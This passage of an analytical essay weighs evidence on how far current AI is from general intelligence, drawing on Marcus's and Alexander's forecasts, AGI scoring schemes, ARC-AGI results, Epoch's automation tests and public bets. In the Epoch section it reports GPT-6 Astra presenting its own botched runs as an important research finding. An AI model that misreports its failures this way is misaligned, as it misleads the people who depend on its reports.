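Marcus concluded that "scaling is no longer the essence of innovation". In *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, a conversation with the physicist Brian Greene published by the World Science Festival, he argued that the field was quietly abandoning the idea of just making models bigger. By November, according to a column in the Argentine outlet Infobae, companies were being accused of knowing this and letting the public believe otherwise.

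Marcus has good evidence that rules outside a model can achieve what training alone doesn't. In 2024 OpenAI wanted a model to give every answer in an exact format. Training got it to 93 percent on the company's test, and it reached 100 percent only when OpenAI added a rule that blocked any other output. The Infobae column also gives scores from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the models have never seen. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79.3 percent with a minimal harness and 97.7 percent with one adapted to it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 63.9 percent and 99.1 percent, respectively.

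Those scores compare harnesses, but we can also compare models within the same harness. In the minimal harness, the best score rose from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 81.2 percent in November. So a good harness adds a lot to a model that is already capable, but it can't make up for a weak model. GPT-2, for example, probably couldn't write a valid request inside Claude Code.

The usual reply to Marcus is that most of the thinking still happens in the model. The model selects which tool to use, generates the request, and often writes the code that the tool runs. Models are also starting to write much of the software around them. In *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026), engineers at major technology companies say they have stopped writing code themselves. Moonshot reports that an early version of K3 did most of the work of speeding up the low-level programs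 the company's developers depended on. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that his team deletes the instructions and code that each new model makes unnecessary. He said that most of what remains, apart from the visual interface, is security, permissions and automatic checks.

Much of the dispute depends on how broadly "neurosymbolic" is defined. If any hand-written code around a network counts, GPT-2 was neurosymbolic too, because ordinary code picked each token from the 40 most probable and ran the network again. Older symbolic programs put an expert's knowledge into rules, whereas in Claude Code the model supplies the knowledge and the rules mostly control what it is allowed to do. Such rules are quite different from the knowledge and world models that Marcus wanted to build in, and he calls neurosymbolic AI only a starting point. A tool that runs code is closer to the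 original proposal, because it does exact calculation that networks do unreliably.

The accusation that companies have quietly given up on scaling is weaker. They have stopped relying on size alone, but they have done so openly. OpenAI published an article on "harness engineering" in February 2026, and Google DeepMind uses the word "neurosymbolic". Companies are also still making models bigger. Moonshot advertises K3, which has almost 1,900 times as many parameters as GPT-2, as part of a sustained effort to scale.

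### Alexander's forecasts

In his 2022 reply to Marcus on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave a 90 percent chance that the first system most people agree is AGI will descend, in some important way, from the kind of deep learning that produced GPT-3. He gave a 66 percent chance that this would happen without a further paradigm shift centered on deliberately adding the neurosymbolic systems Marcus talks about. He gave a 40 percent chance that AGI would arrive with no further paradigm shift at all, apart from the minimum needed to handle more than short pieces of text, such as sensors or longer attention windows.

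Each forecast adds a condition to the one before, so subtracting them gives the probability of four separate outcomes:

| How AGI arrives | Alexander's implied probability |
|---|---|
| From something other than GPT-3's kind of deep learning | 10% |
| From deep learning plus a deliberately added neurosymbolic system | 24% |
| From deep learning plus some other paradigm shift | 26% |
| From deep learning with no further paradigm shift | 40% |

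The 90 percent forecast looks good. Every system that people now seriously discuss as close to AGI is a large neural network that learned first by prediction. The condition "in some important way" is also easy to meet, since even a system that used a language model as one component among many might satisfy it. The forecast could still fail if these systems stall and another method, such as the one Yann LeCun favors, reaches AGI first.

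Whether the 66 percent forecast comes true depends on how one classifies the harness. Marcus would presumably count Claude Code as the added system. But Alexander wrote of a "deliberate human addition", and that description poorly fits an agent whose model chooses its own tools and writes its own code. If Cherny's team is typical, each new model also needs less of what people added. The forecast seems more likely than not to come true, though people will almost certainly dispute the wording.

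The 40 percent forecast is the hardest to judge. Many people call reinforcement learning for reasoning a new paradigm, which would make the forecast false if AGI depends on it. But Alexander's test was that the eventual AGI should not differ from the AI of 2022 much more than that AI differed from the AI of 2015. This allows for quite a large change, since researchers invented the transformer in 2017. Reinforcement learning with neural networks was already well known in 2015. K3's new attention method mostly reduces the computation needed for longer texts, and Alexander explicitly allowed for that. By his test the forecast looks sound, but someone who reads "no further paradigm shifts" strictly could say it has already failed.

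The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 specialists in March 2025, and 76 percent thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. That fits Alexander's 40 percent fairly well, but the survey came before most of the progress with agents.

None of the three forecasts can be scored until most people agree that some system is AGI, because all three are about that system. Alexander also made two forecasts for 2030 that can be scored whether or not anyone has built AGI. He gave a 97 percent chance that by then there would be a language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better than those of 2022, and a 66 percent chance that there would be one that makes few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning, perhaps doing better than a ten-year-old.

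### Would the same systems have come without GPT-2?

An invention can be an ancestor of later ones without having been necessary for them. Today's telephones descend from Alexander Graham Bell's, but Elisha Gray filed papers for a similar device on the day Bell applied for his patent in 1876, so we would probably have had telephones without Bell.

GPT-2's main ingredients predated it. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and in June 2018 OpenAI trained a smaller model, the first GPT, to predict the next token. The plan to make such models bigger was also older. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper and now heads Anthropic, has said he hypothesized in 2017 that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, data and training time.

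Many of the later parts came from elsewhere. The improved feed-forward design used in gpt-oss dates from 2020, and its way of representing word order dates from 2021. Both would have been useful in any transformer, so neither depended on GPT-2 in particular.

GPT-2 showed that such a model could attempt tasks nobody had trained it for. Its direct influence on GPT-3 is well documented. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes the same design as GPT-2's, except that GPT-3's layers alternate between dense and sparse attention. If GPT-2 had translated no French, OpenAI might have been slower to pay for a model a hundred times larger.

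Leading developers now use very similar networks, but we can't tell from this whether they would have found the design anyway. Raschka guesses at two reasons for the similarity: employees often move between companies, and nobody has found anything better than the transformer. If the design spread with the employees, the similarity is inherited. But if each company tried the alternatives and kept what worked best, they would probably have arrived at much the same design without GPT-2.

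Without GPT-2, similar AI would probably still have arrived, perhaps a year or two later, though nobody can test this. Such a delay would hardly affect the claim that today's AI descends from GPT-2, because a model can be an ancestor even if another could have taken its place. It does matter for the claim about how far GPT-2 moved AI toward general intelligence. If someone else would have done the same thing a year later, GPT-2 itself saved about a year, even if its method covered much more of the distance.

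## Can the distance to AGI be given as a score?

Anyone who claims that GPT-2's method covered a large or small share of the distance to AGI needs a way to measure that distance. Researchers have graded AI systems by comparing them with skilled people, averaged the systems' results on tests of separate abilities, and measured how efficiently the systems learn something new. The resulting scores are much more informative about what a system can do now than about how much work is left.

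### Grades for performance and breadth

Google DeepMind's scale from "No AI" to "Superhuman" comes from *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues. The grades depend on how a system compares with people:

| Grade | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none |
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
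| 3. Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone |

Each system also counts as either narrow or general. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso. A program gets a grade as a general system only if it performs at that level on most of a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills.

Accounts of the paper differ on how it graded the language models of its day. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, report that models from around 2024 counted as Emerging AGI, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives the grade as "Competent" narrow AI. Both can be true, since a model can match skilled adults at a few tasks, such as writing short essays, and do poorly at most others.

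The scheme's main weakness is that Morris and colleagues did not supply a list of tasks. Suppose a list has ten tasks, seven of which involve only text, and a model matches the median skilled adult on those seven. It is Competent at most tasks, so it counts as Competent AGI. If someone adds ten tasks that require remembering a client for months, the same model is Competent at only seven of twenty and loses the grade.

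Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the scheme makes breadth all or nothing. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, they propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds one middle category, "broad". These finer divisions describe systems better but still need a list of tasks.

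Google DeepMind returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which treats the levels as a first step. The paper argues that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people, and it proposes a list of the mental abilities an AGI should match.

Even with a perfect list of tasks, grades would only rank systems. Developers might take a year to get from the 50th percentile to the 90th and ten more to reach the 99th, or the other way around. Percentiles describe how skill varies among people, and we have no reason to expect this variation to match how hard it is to build a machine with that skill.

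### An average of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a single number instead. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in its range of mental abilities and its skill at each. Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors.

To make the definition measurable, they took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of studies of how people's results on different mental tests go together. Each ability is worth 10 points, and the points add up to the score. In other words, the score is a plain average:

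AGI score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

Here each s is the percentage of the available points that a system earns for one ability. These are the results for two OpenAI models, in points out of 10:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
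| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores for individual abilities are more useful than the total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn continually from recent experience, as a new employee does. The individual scores also show where the progress came from. Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 10 were for seeing and hearing.

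Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. That is a reasonable choice, but not a discovery about intelligence, and other choices give quite different totals:

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every ability | 27% | 57% |
| 20% each for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning; the other six share 20% | 39% | 79% |
| 5% each for those four; the other six share 80% | 21% | 46% |

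GPT-5 scores about twice as high as GPT-4 with each set of weights, so it is safe to conclude that it improved a lot. But the figure of 57 percent depends on the weights chosen. Someone who cares most about academic skills could honestly report 79 percent from the same results, and someone who cares most about memory and perception could report 46 percent.

An average also lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Imagine two systems:

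- System A earns 90 percent on each of the ten abilities.
- System B earns 100 percent on nine abilities and 0 percent on storing long-term memories.

Both score 90 percent. System A might be slightly less capable than an educated adult. System B is brilliant on any given day but forgets everything by the next, so it could not take over a job that depends on getting to know a customer or learning from last week's mistake.

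One remedy is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten results and takes the tenth root. System A still gets 90 percent, but System B gets 0 because its zero for storing memories makes the whole product zero. If System B earned 1 percent for storing memories, it would get 63 percent. But the geometric mean also gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a 0, so it doesn't show any of the progress between them. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers a compromise that penalizes uneven profiles less severely, and scoring of this kind lowers GPT-5 from 57 percent to about 24 percent.

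I would least trust the assumption that tests designed for people measure the same abilities in machines. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so we can learn a lot about a person from a few tests. GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 for reasoning, a combination that would be very rare in a person, so a good result on one test is weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's.

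The score leaves out physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that it does not directly predict automation, which GPT-5's results support. A reader commenting on an Epoch AI article contrasts GPT-5's score of 57 percent with its result on the Remote Labor Index, where it acceptably completed only 1.7 percent of 240 real freelance projects.

### The cost of gaining a skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, had already argued that performance is the wrong thing to measure. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, pointed out that developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data or enough hand-written rules. In Chollet's view, intelligence is the process that produces skills, and the way to measure it is by how efficiently a system gains skills it was not prepared for. Much simplified, the definition is:

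intelligence ≈ the average, over many tasks, of (skill gained × how new the task was) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two programs each start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after 90 units of practice and the other after 9,990. Knowledge and practice add up to 100 units for the first program and 10,000 for the second, so the first is 100 times as efficient, although they would tie in a tournament.

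Chollet proposed a test to go with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that colored blocks fall as if by gravity, or that everything except the largest shape is erased. No two puzzles have the same rule, so memorizing rules does not help. The puzzles rely only on notions nearly everyone has, such as counting and movement. A second version in 2025 removed puzzles that programs could solve by brute force, and its puzzles usually combined two or more rules. People spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each attempt.

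The third version, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

(moves a person needed / moves the AI needed)²

with a maximum of 1. The person is the second best of ten who were playing for the first time. If that person needed 10 moves, an AI that needed 20 gets 25 percent, and one that needed 100 gets 1 percent. A system that finished every level with 11 percent more moves than the person would score 81 percent.

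### Three tests, three steep climbs

The table lists results for general-purpose language models on all three versions. Results on the third come from runs with the minimal harness that ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the tests, uses to compare companies.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5% | | |
| o3 (preview) | December 2024 | 76% | | |
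| o3 (as released) | April 2025 | | 3% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | | | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | summer 2026 | over 90% | over 90% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | | | 81.2% |

Some of these figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Alberto noted that the previous GPT model had scored 0.43 percent on the third version three months before GPT-5.6 Sol, and predicted that models would master that version by the end of the year, as they had the earlier ones. The prediction was nearly right.

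ARC Prize also runs contests for smaller programs that work without an internet connection. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the second version's private puzzles rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026. The average person gets about 60 percent on the second version, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025). That figure may be too low. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* suggests that some puzzles have more than one reasonable answer, so a good solver could miss the intended one.

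ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the game levels. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9 percent. ARC Prize also observed it turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, which it used to plan. These results are evidence against any doubt in 2019 that GPT-2's line of models could ever solve new problems.

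It is less clear whether such scores show *efficient* learning, because the tests leave out most of the denominator in Chollet's fraction. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an "opinionated decision" to represent every resource by the number of moves. This excludes computation and anything learned before the test, including a person's few decades of experience and a model's training on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found systems with similar accuracy on the earlier versions whose costs differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

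Training can also prepare a model for a type of puzzle without including the specific puzzles on the test. The Decoder points out that Opus 5 was the first model Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results would be expected if Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, although Ning's test cannot show what the training included.

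### High puzzle scores from small programs

A program can do fairly well at these puzzles without general ability. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a 2026 program with no neural network. It looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It starts with many candidates, then repeatedly changes them and keeps the better ones, guided by built-in detectors for basic patterns. Among programs that fit the examples, it prefers shorter ones, on the principle that the best explanation of data is the one that compresses it the most.

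AlexNot scored 13.33 percent on the public puzzles of the second version, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger call this on par with the top three entries of 2025, which is generous, because those entries scored 24, 17 and 13 percent on private puzzles (ARC Prize, 2025). But a combination of AlexNot and the 2025 winner, a neural network, scored 31.5 percent on the contest's leaderboard. This gives some support to Marcus's view that the two approaches work better together.

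AlexNot also scored more than four times as high as o3 had in April 2025, though on a different set of puzzles. Yet o3 could write software, explain the French Revolution and solve difficult mathematics problems, while AlexNot cannot read a sentence. If ARC-AGI-2 scores measured how close a system is to AGI, AlexNot would be closer than o3, which is absurd.

Neural networks can be just as specialized. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer trained only on ARC puzzles, with 75 million parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2. It solved about 76 percent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, close to o3's score on the semi-private ones, but only 17 percent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test tied so closely to one kind of puzzle may measure aptitude for that kind.

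Case and Danger make a fair point in Chollet's defense, which is that ARC was meant to detect a bare minimum of the ability to handle new problems, not the arrival of AGI. On that reading, a high score shows only that one obstacle is gone, though a low score is good evidence that something is missing. ARC Prize describes its tests as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and makes a new one whenever models master the last. It plans to launch a fourth version in early 2027, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas. The series has no final score that would amount to AGI, so scoring 81 percent on the third version does not mean that a system is 81 percent of the way there.

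### Would an employer accept the work?

Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, including designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research. Graders checked each result against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100 percent means that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65 percent in the first round.

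Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65 percent of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, the models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. One such mistake can make the rest of a report useless, however many requirements the report meets.

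Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of many other tests. Two Claude models met the lower standard Epoch would expect of a contractor at analyzing a data center.

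"None on any task" makes AI look less capable than it is. Before the first round, Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready. Epoch is also a small research organization with high standards, so its tasks, like the software tasks METR uses to estimate time horizons, are not a fair sample of human work.

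The results still show that a model can score well on parts of a task and fail completely by the standard that matters to an employer. A model could improve from 65 to 95 percent and save Epoch some editing without replacing anyone, in which case the last 5 points would make far more difference than the previous 30.

### Is 57 percent 57 percent of the way?

Gaining one point on a test can take far more work than gaining another, and the score doesn't show the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled, to 38.3 percent, when the company let the model keep its reasoning between moves and summarize its earlier work. OpenAI gained those points without retraining the model, but a point for storing long-term memories might require a new method of learning.

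We can try to turn Hendrycks and colleagues' scores into a forecast. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that rate, gaining the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years, and AGI would arrive in early 2029.

The same table also supports a forecast that the total will never reach 100, if each score keeps changing at the same rate. The scores for storing memories, retrieving them and speed did not improve between the two models, and these abilities account for 23 of the missing 43 points.

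I don't think either forecast deserves much confidence. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning and GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10, so the gloomy method would have been badly wrong about GPT-5. The ARC scores are just as hard to extrapolate. Language models took about four years to go from 0 to 5 percent on the first version, then seven months to go from 5 to 76 percent. In early 2024, a forecaster who assumed steady progress would have expected the second stage to take more than 50 years.

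A high score, on the other hand, can make AGI seem closer than it is. Developers work on what they know how to improve, so the easy points are likely to come first, and the last few may take longer than all the others. Bar-Hillel's warning about first steps applies here too.

The remaining effort also depends on things other than the model. The same unsolved problem might take ten years with a few researchers, but one year with thousands of researchers, more computing power, and AI systems that do much of the research. Estimating distance in this sense requires knowing which problems are left, how hard each one is, and how quickly developers can work on them, and a percentage includes none of this.

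### What GPT-2 would have scored

None of these measures would have made GPT-2 look like an important step in 2019. Under the DeepMind scheme, it might have been Emerging at a few tasks, such as translating French into English, which it could do better than someone who knew no French. But it was far below ordinary people at reading comprehension and summarizing, so it would hardly have qualified as Emerging across most tasks.

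A generous guess is that GPT-2 would have scored 5 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. It would have received some credit for grammar, perhaps a little for knowledge, and none for vision, hearing or storing memories. It might have gained a point or two for speed, since it wrote much faster than people.

GPT-2 would almost certainly have scored 0 on the first ARC test, as the much larger GPT-3 did. Many of the puzzles would not have fitted into its input. The largest grids have 900 squares, so a pair of them takes about 1,800 tokens at one token per square, and GPT-2 could process only 1,024. GPT-2 looks even worse by Chollet's definition, because it had used 40 gigabytes of text to gain very modest skills. It could not have started any of Epoch's tasks.

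These would have accurately described what GPT-2 could do, but they would have been poor predictors of what its method would lead to. The models that now score 81 percent on ARC-AGI-3 descend from that method.

Scores designed around human ability also distinguish poorly between very weak systems. The full-sized GPT-2 beat the smallest version on factual questions by only about three percentage points. That difference would almost disappear on a scale where an educated adult scores 100, but it was among the few signs at the time that making the model larger would help. To detect GPT-2's importance, a measure would have needed to be sensitive to small improvements near the bottom of the scale, as loss is.

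## How can a claim of partial progress be put to a fair test?

None of these scales could have settled the argument over GPT-2, because neither side had said beforehand what result would prove it wrong. A bet makes people say this in advance. In June 2022, Alexander bet Vitor, a commenter on his blog, about AI image generators. The bet took three years to settle and involved a mistaken claim of victory and two outside judges. Marcus then disputed what the result had proved.

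### The raven, the llama and the fox

In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), Alexander describes testing DALL-E 2, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions, just after OpenAI released it. When he asked for a red sphere on a blue cube beside a yellow pyramid, it drew most of the shapes and colors but combined them wrongly, a failure of compositionality. He guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such problems after a few months of research. Vitor replied that these systems lacked "an actual internal world model" and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general intelligence.

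They bet $100 on five prompts. On June 1, 2025, the best image model they could access would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Gwern, who wrote the essay on the scaling hypothesis, would settle any disagreement. Some image models refused to draw people, so the pictures could show robots instead.

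| Prompt | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, Sept. 2022 | DALL-E 3, Jan. 2024 | Imagen 3, Dec. 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in its mouth | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Digital art: child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | no | no | no | yes | yes |
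| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **Total** | **0** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **5** |

Alexander first claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022). He gave Google's Imagen credit for the cat, the llama and the basketball, and counted a robot in a hat as a farmer. Readers protested, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labeling company Surge, had his staff grade the pictures. They accepted only the cat. The best attempt at a bell looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander agreed to wait until 2025.

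Chen graded again in January 2024 and gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. Users of prediction markets had put the chance of a win that year at 62 percent, and some were furious. Alexander could not reach Chen to grade Imagen 3, so he scored it himself and gave it three. On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern ruled that Alexander had clearly won, and counted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

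The winning rule was more lenient than it sounds. Suppose a model draws each prompt correctly one time in ten. In ten tries at a prompt, it has a 65 percent chance of producing at least one correct picture (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That gives it about a 77 percent chance of winning the bet by succeeding on at least three of the five prompts. GPT-4o drew all five correctly on the first try, which is far better evidence, since a model that succeeds one time in ten would do that only once in 100,000 attempts.

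Alexander won, but by the graders' standard the fix took years rather than the few months he had first predicted. Vitor's forecast did worse, because GPT-4o drew the five scenes without being a general intelligence. Either the problem was easier than Vitor thought, or a model could draw those scenes without solving it.

### Marcus's reply

The day after Alexander's 2025 post, Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won and that image models had improved. He objected to the word "master", which Alexander had used to describe what the bet was about. Marcus called this a motte and bailey, an argument in which someone proves a modest claim and then celebrates a much bolder one. GPT-4o's success with five prompts didn't show that it could combine parts in general.

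He also raised the possibility of contamination, where test questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data. The five prompts had been public for three years. Even if nobody copied them, a company can hire people to make training examples for any weakness critics have pointed out.

Contamination is hard to rule out because a model's training can include questions similar to a test's without including the test questions themselves. In *UniEvo-VL* (2026), the researchers took the usual precaution for GenEval, a popular test of image models, by making sure that none of their training prompts matched any of the 553 test prompts. But they drew the training prompts from material in GenEval's format, so the model was still trained on the type of question in the test.

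Marcus therefore tried a new prompt, asking GPT-4o for five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed all four times. In one picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel. He found half a dozen such failures in less than an hour.

This shows that GPT-4o had not mastered compositionality, but it doesn't show that its earlier success was due to contamination. Marcus's prompt was harder as well as newer, with five characters who each had something odd about them. A test for contamination would have to compare the old prompts with new ones of equal difficulty. Marcus mentions one that comes close, a scientist in a nightclub with a red basketball on top of a blue frisbee, and GPT-4o drew it correctly.

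Alexander had already reported a picture that GPT-4o couldn't get quite right. He had asked for a fox in lipstick reading a newspaper that announced Alexander's victory, with a basketball under one arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, though he admitted that he couldn't prove this and that the model has access to the prompt throughout. He expected the problem to go away when models could plan a picture, draw part of it and check the prompt before continuing.

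Marcus offered Alexander a new bet. He predicted that failures like these would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models.

### How image models do on new prompts

With a year to go, that prediction looks likely to come true for image models, although they have become much better at simple scenes. In *LogicVal*, Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026) used scenes of colored blocks much like Alexander's sphere and cube. They generated 509 prompts from formal rules, and two people marked the objects in the 3,887 pictures that four models produced. The best model satisfied 98 percent of requirements about a single object, such as including something red. It satisfied 53 percent of complicated rules about several objects, such as allowing only red things to stand to the right of anything else.

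Combining requirements caused the most trouble. The best model's success rate fell from 84 percent with one requirement to 20 percent with several. If each requirement independently had an 84 percent chance of success, the model would satisfy all of three requirements 59 percent of the time (0.84³) and all of six 35 percent of the time (0.84⁶). The observed 20 percent is lower than either, which suggests that the requirements interfere with one another. But only 50 of Abraham and colleagues' prompts combined several requirements and were possible to draw, and these may have included more of the difficult rules.

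*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests image models on 801 prompts chosen to find what the best models still get wrong. One prompt asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another for a compass whose needle points at the setting sun. The best model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement on 23.9 percent of the prompts. Four successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-Image scored 5.2, 6.0, 10.2 and 14.9 percent, so the models are improving even on prompts chosen to be hard for them.

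The same study gives Alexander's idea about planning some support. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts before the newest GPT-Image drew them, the score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 percent. On prompts that require a calculation, such as the one about dice, it rose from 6.5 to 55.8 percent, so much of the failure on those prompts must have come from not working out what to draw. On prompts about spatial arrangement, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra, which drew by writing a program, scored 40.5 percent overall, higher than any image model, though its pictures were less attractive.

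Other tests had similar results. *DynEval* (2026) found current models strong on basic objects and ordinary spatial relations, but weak at counting and at unusual sizes. *NumBench* (2026), which tests counts of up to 100, found that objects go missing or merge when a prompt asks for many of them.

These results suggest that contamination doesn't explain all of the progress since 2022, because the models also do well on simple prompts that nobody had published. They also show that Marcus was right to reject the word "master", but they don't show how well people would do on the same prompts. An ordinary person could surely put a few blocks in the right places, but might well lose count while drawing 35 objects.

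### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

Marcus has another bet running, on a much broader claim. He and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* in December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

An AI system would have to follow a new film and know when to laugh, answer questions about a new novel, write *New York Times*-quality obituaries without inventing anything, and learn almost any new video game within hours. It would also have to write legal briefs without citing imaginary cases, produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description, and turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check. The last three tasks are to write a Pulitzer-caliber book, write an Oscar-caliber screenplay and make a Nobel-caliber discovery, all with little or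 no human involvement. Brundage needs the system to do at least one of these three, because there are only seven other tasks.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. As an ordinary wager, this would make sense for Brundage only if he thought he had more than a 91 percent chance of winning. The 54 people who entered early forecasts on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 percent chance.

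The bettors' chosen judges will decide the result, but so far the only count comes from one of the bettors. On September 2, 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put the number of tasks that AI had solved at "approximately zero". That count is harder to defend now because, by November, models had mastered most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, though these are much smaller than commercial video games.

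That month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, also proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. That makes the proof better evidence than a success that people call important only afterwards. But it doesn't clearly complete any of Brundage's tasks. Alpöge guided part of the approach, so the judges would have to decide whether that counts as "little" human involvement. They would also have to decide whether a mathematical proof can be Nobel-caliber, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Claude's proof is in computer-checkable form, but the task involving such proofs is to convert other people's papers into that form.

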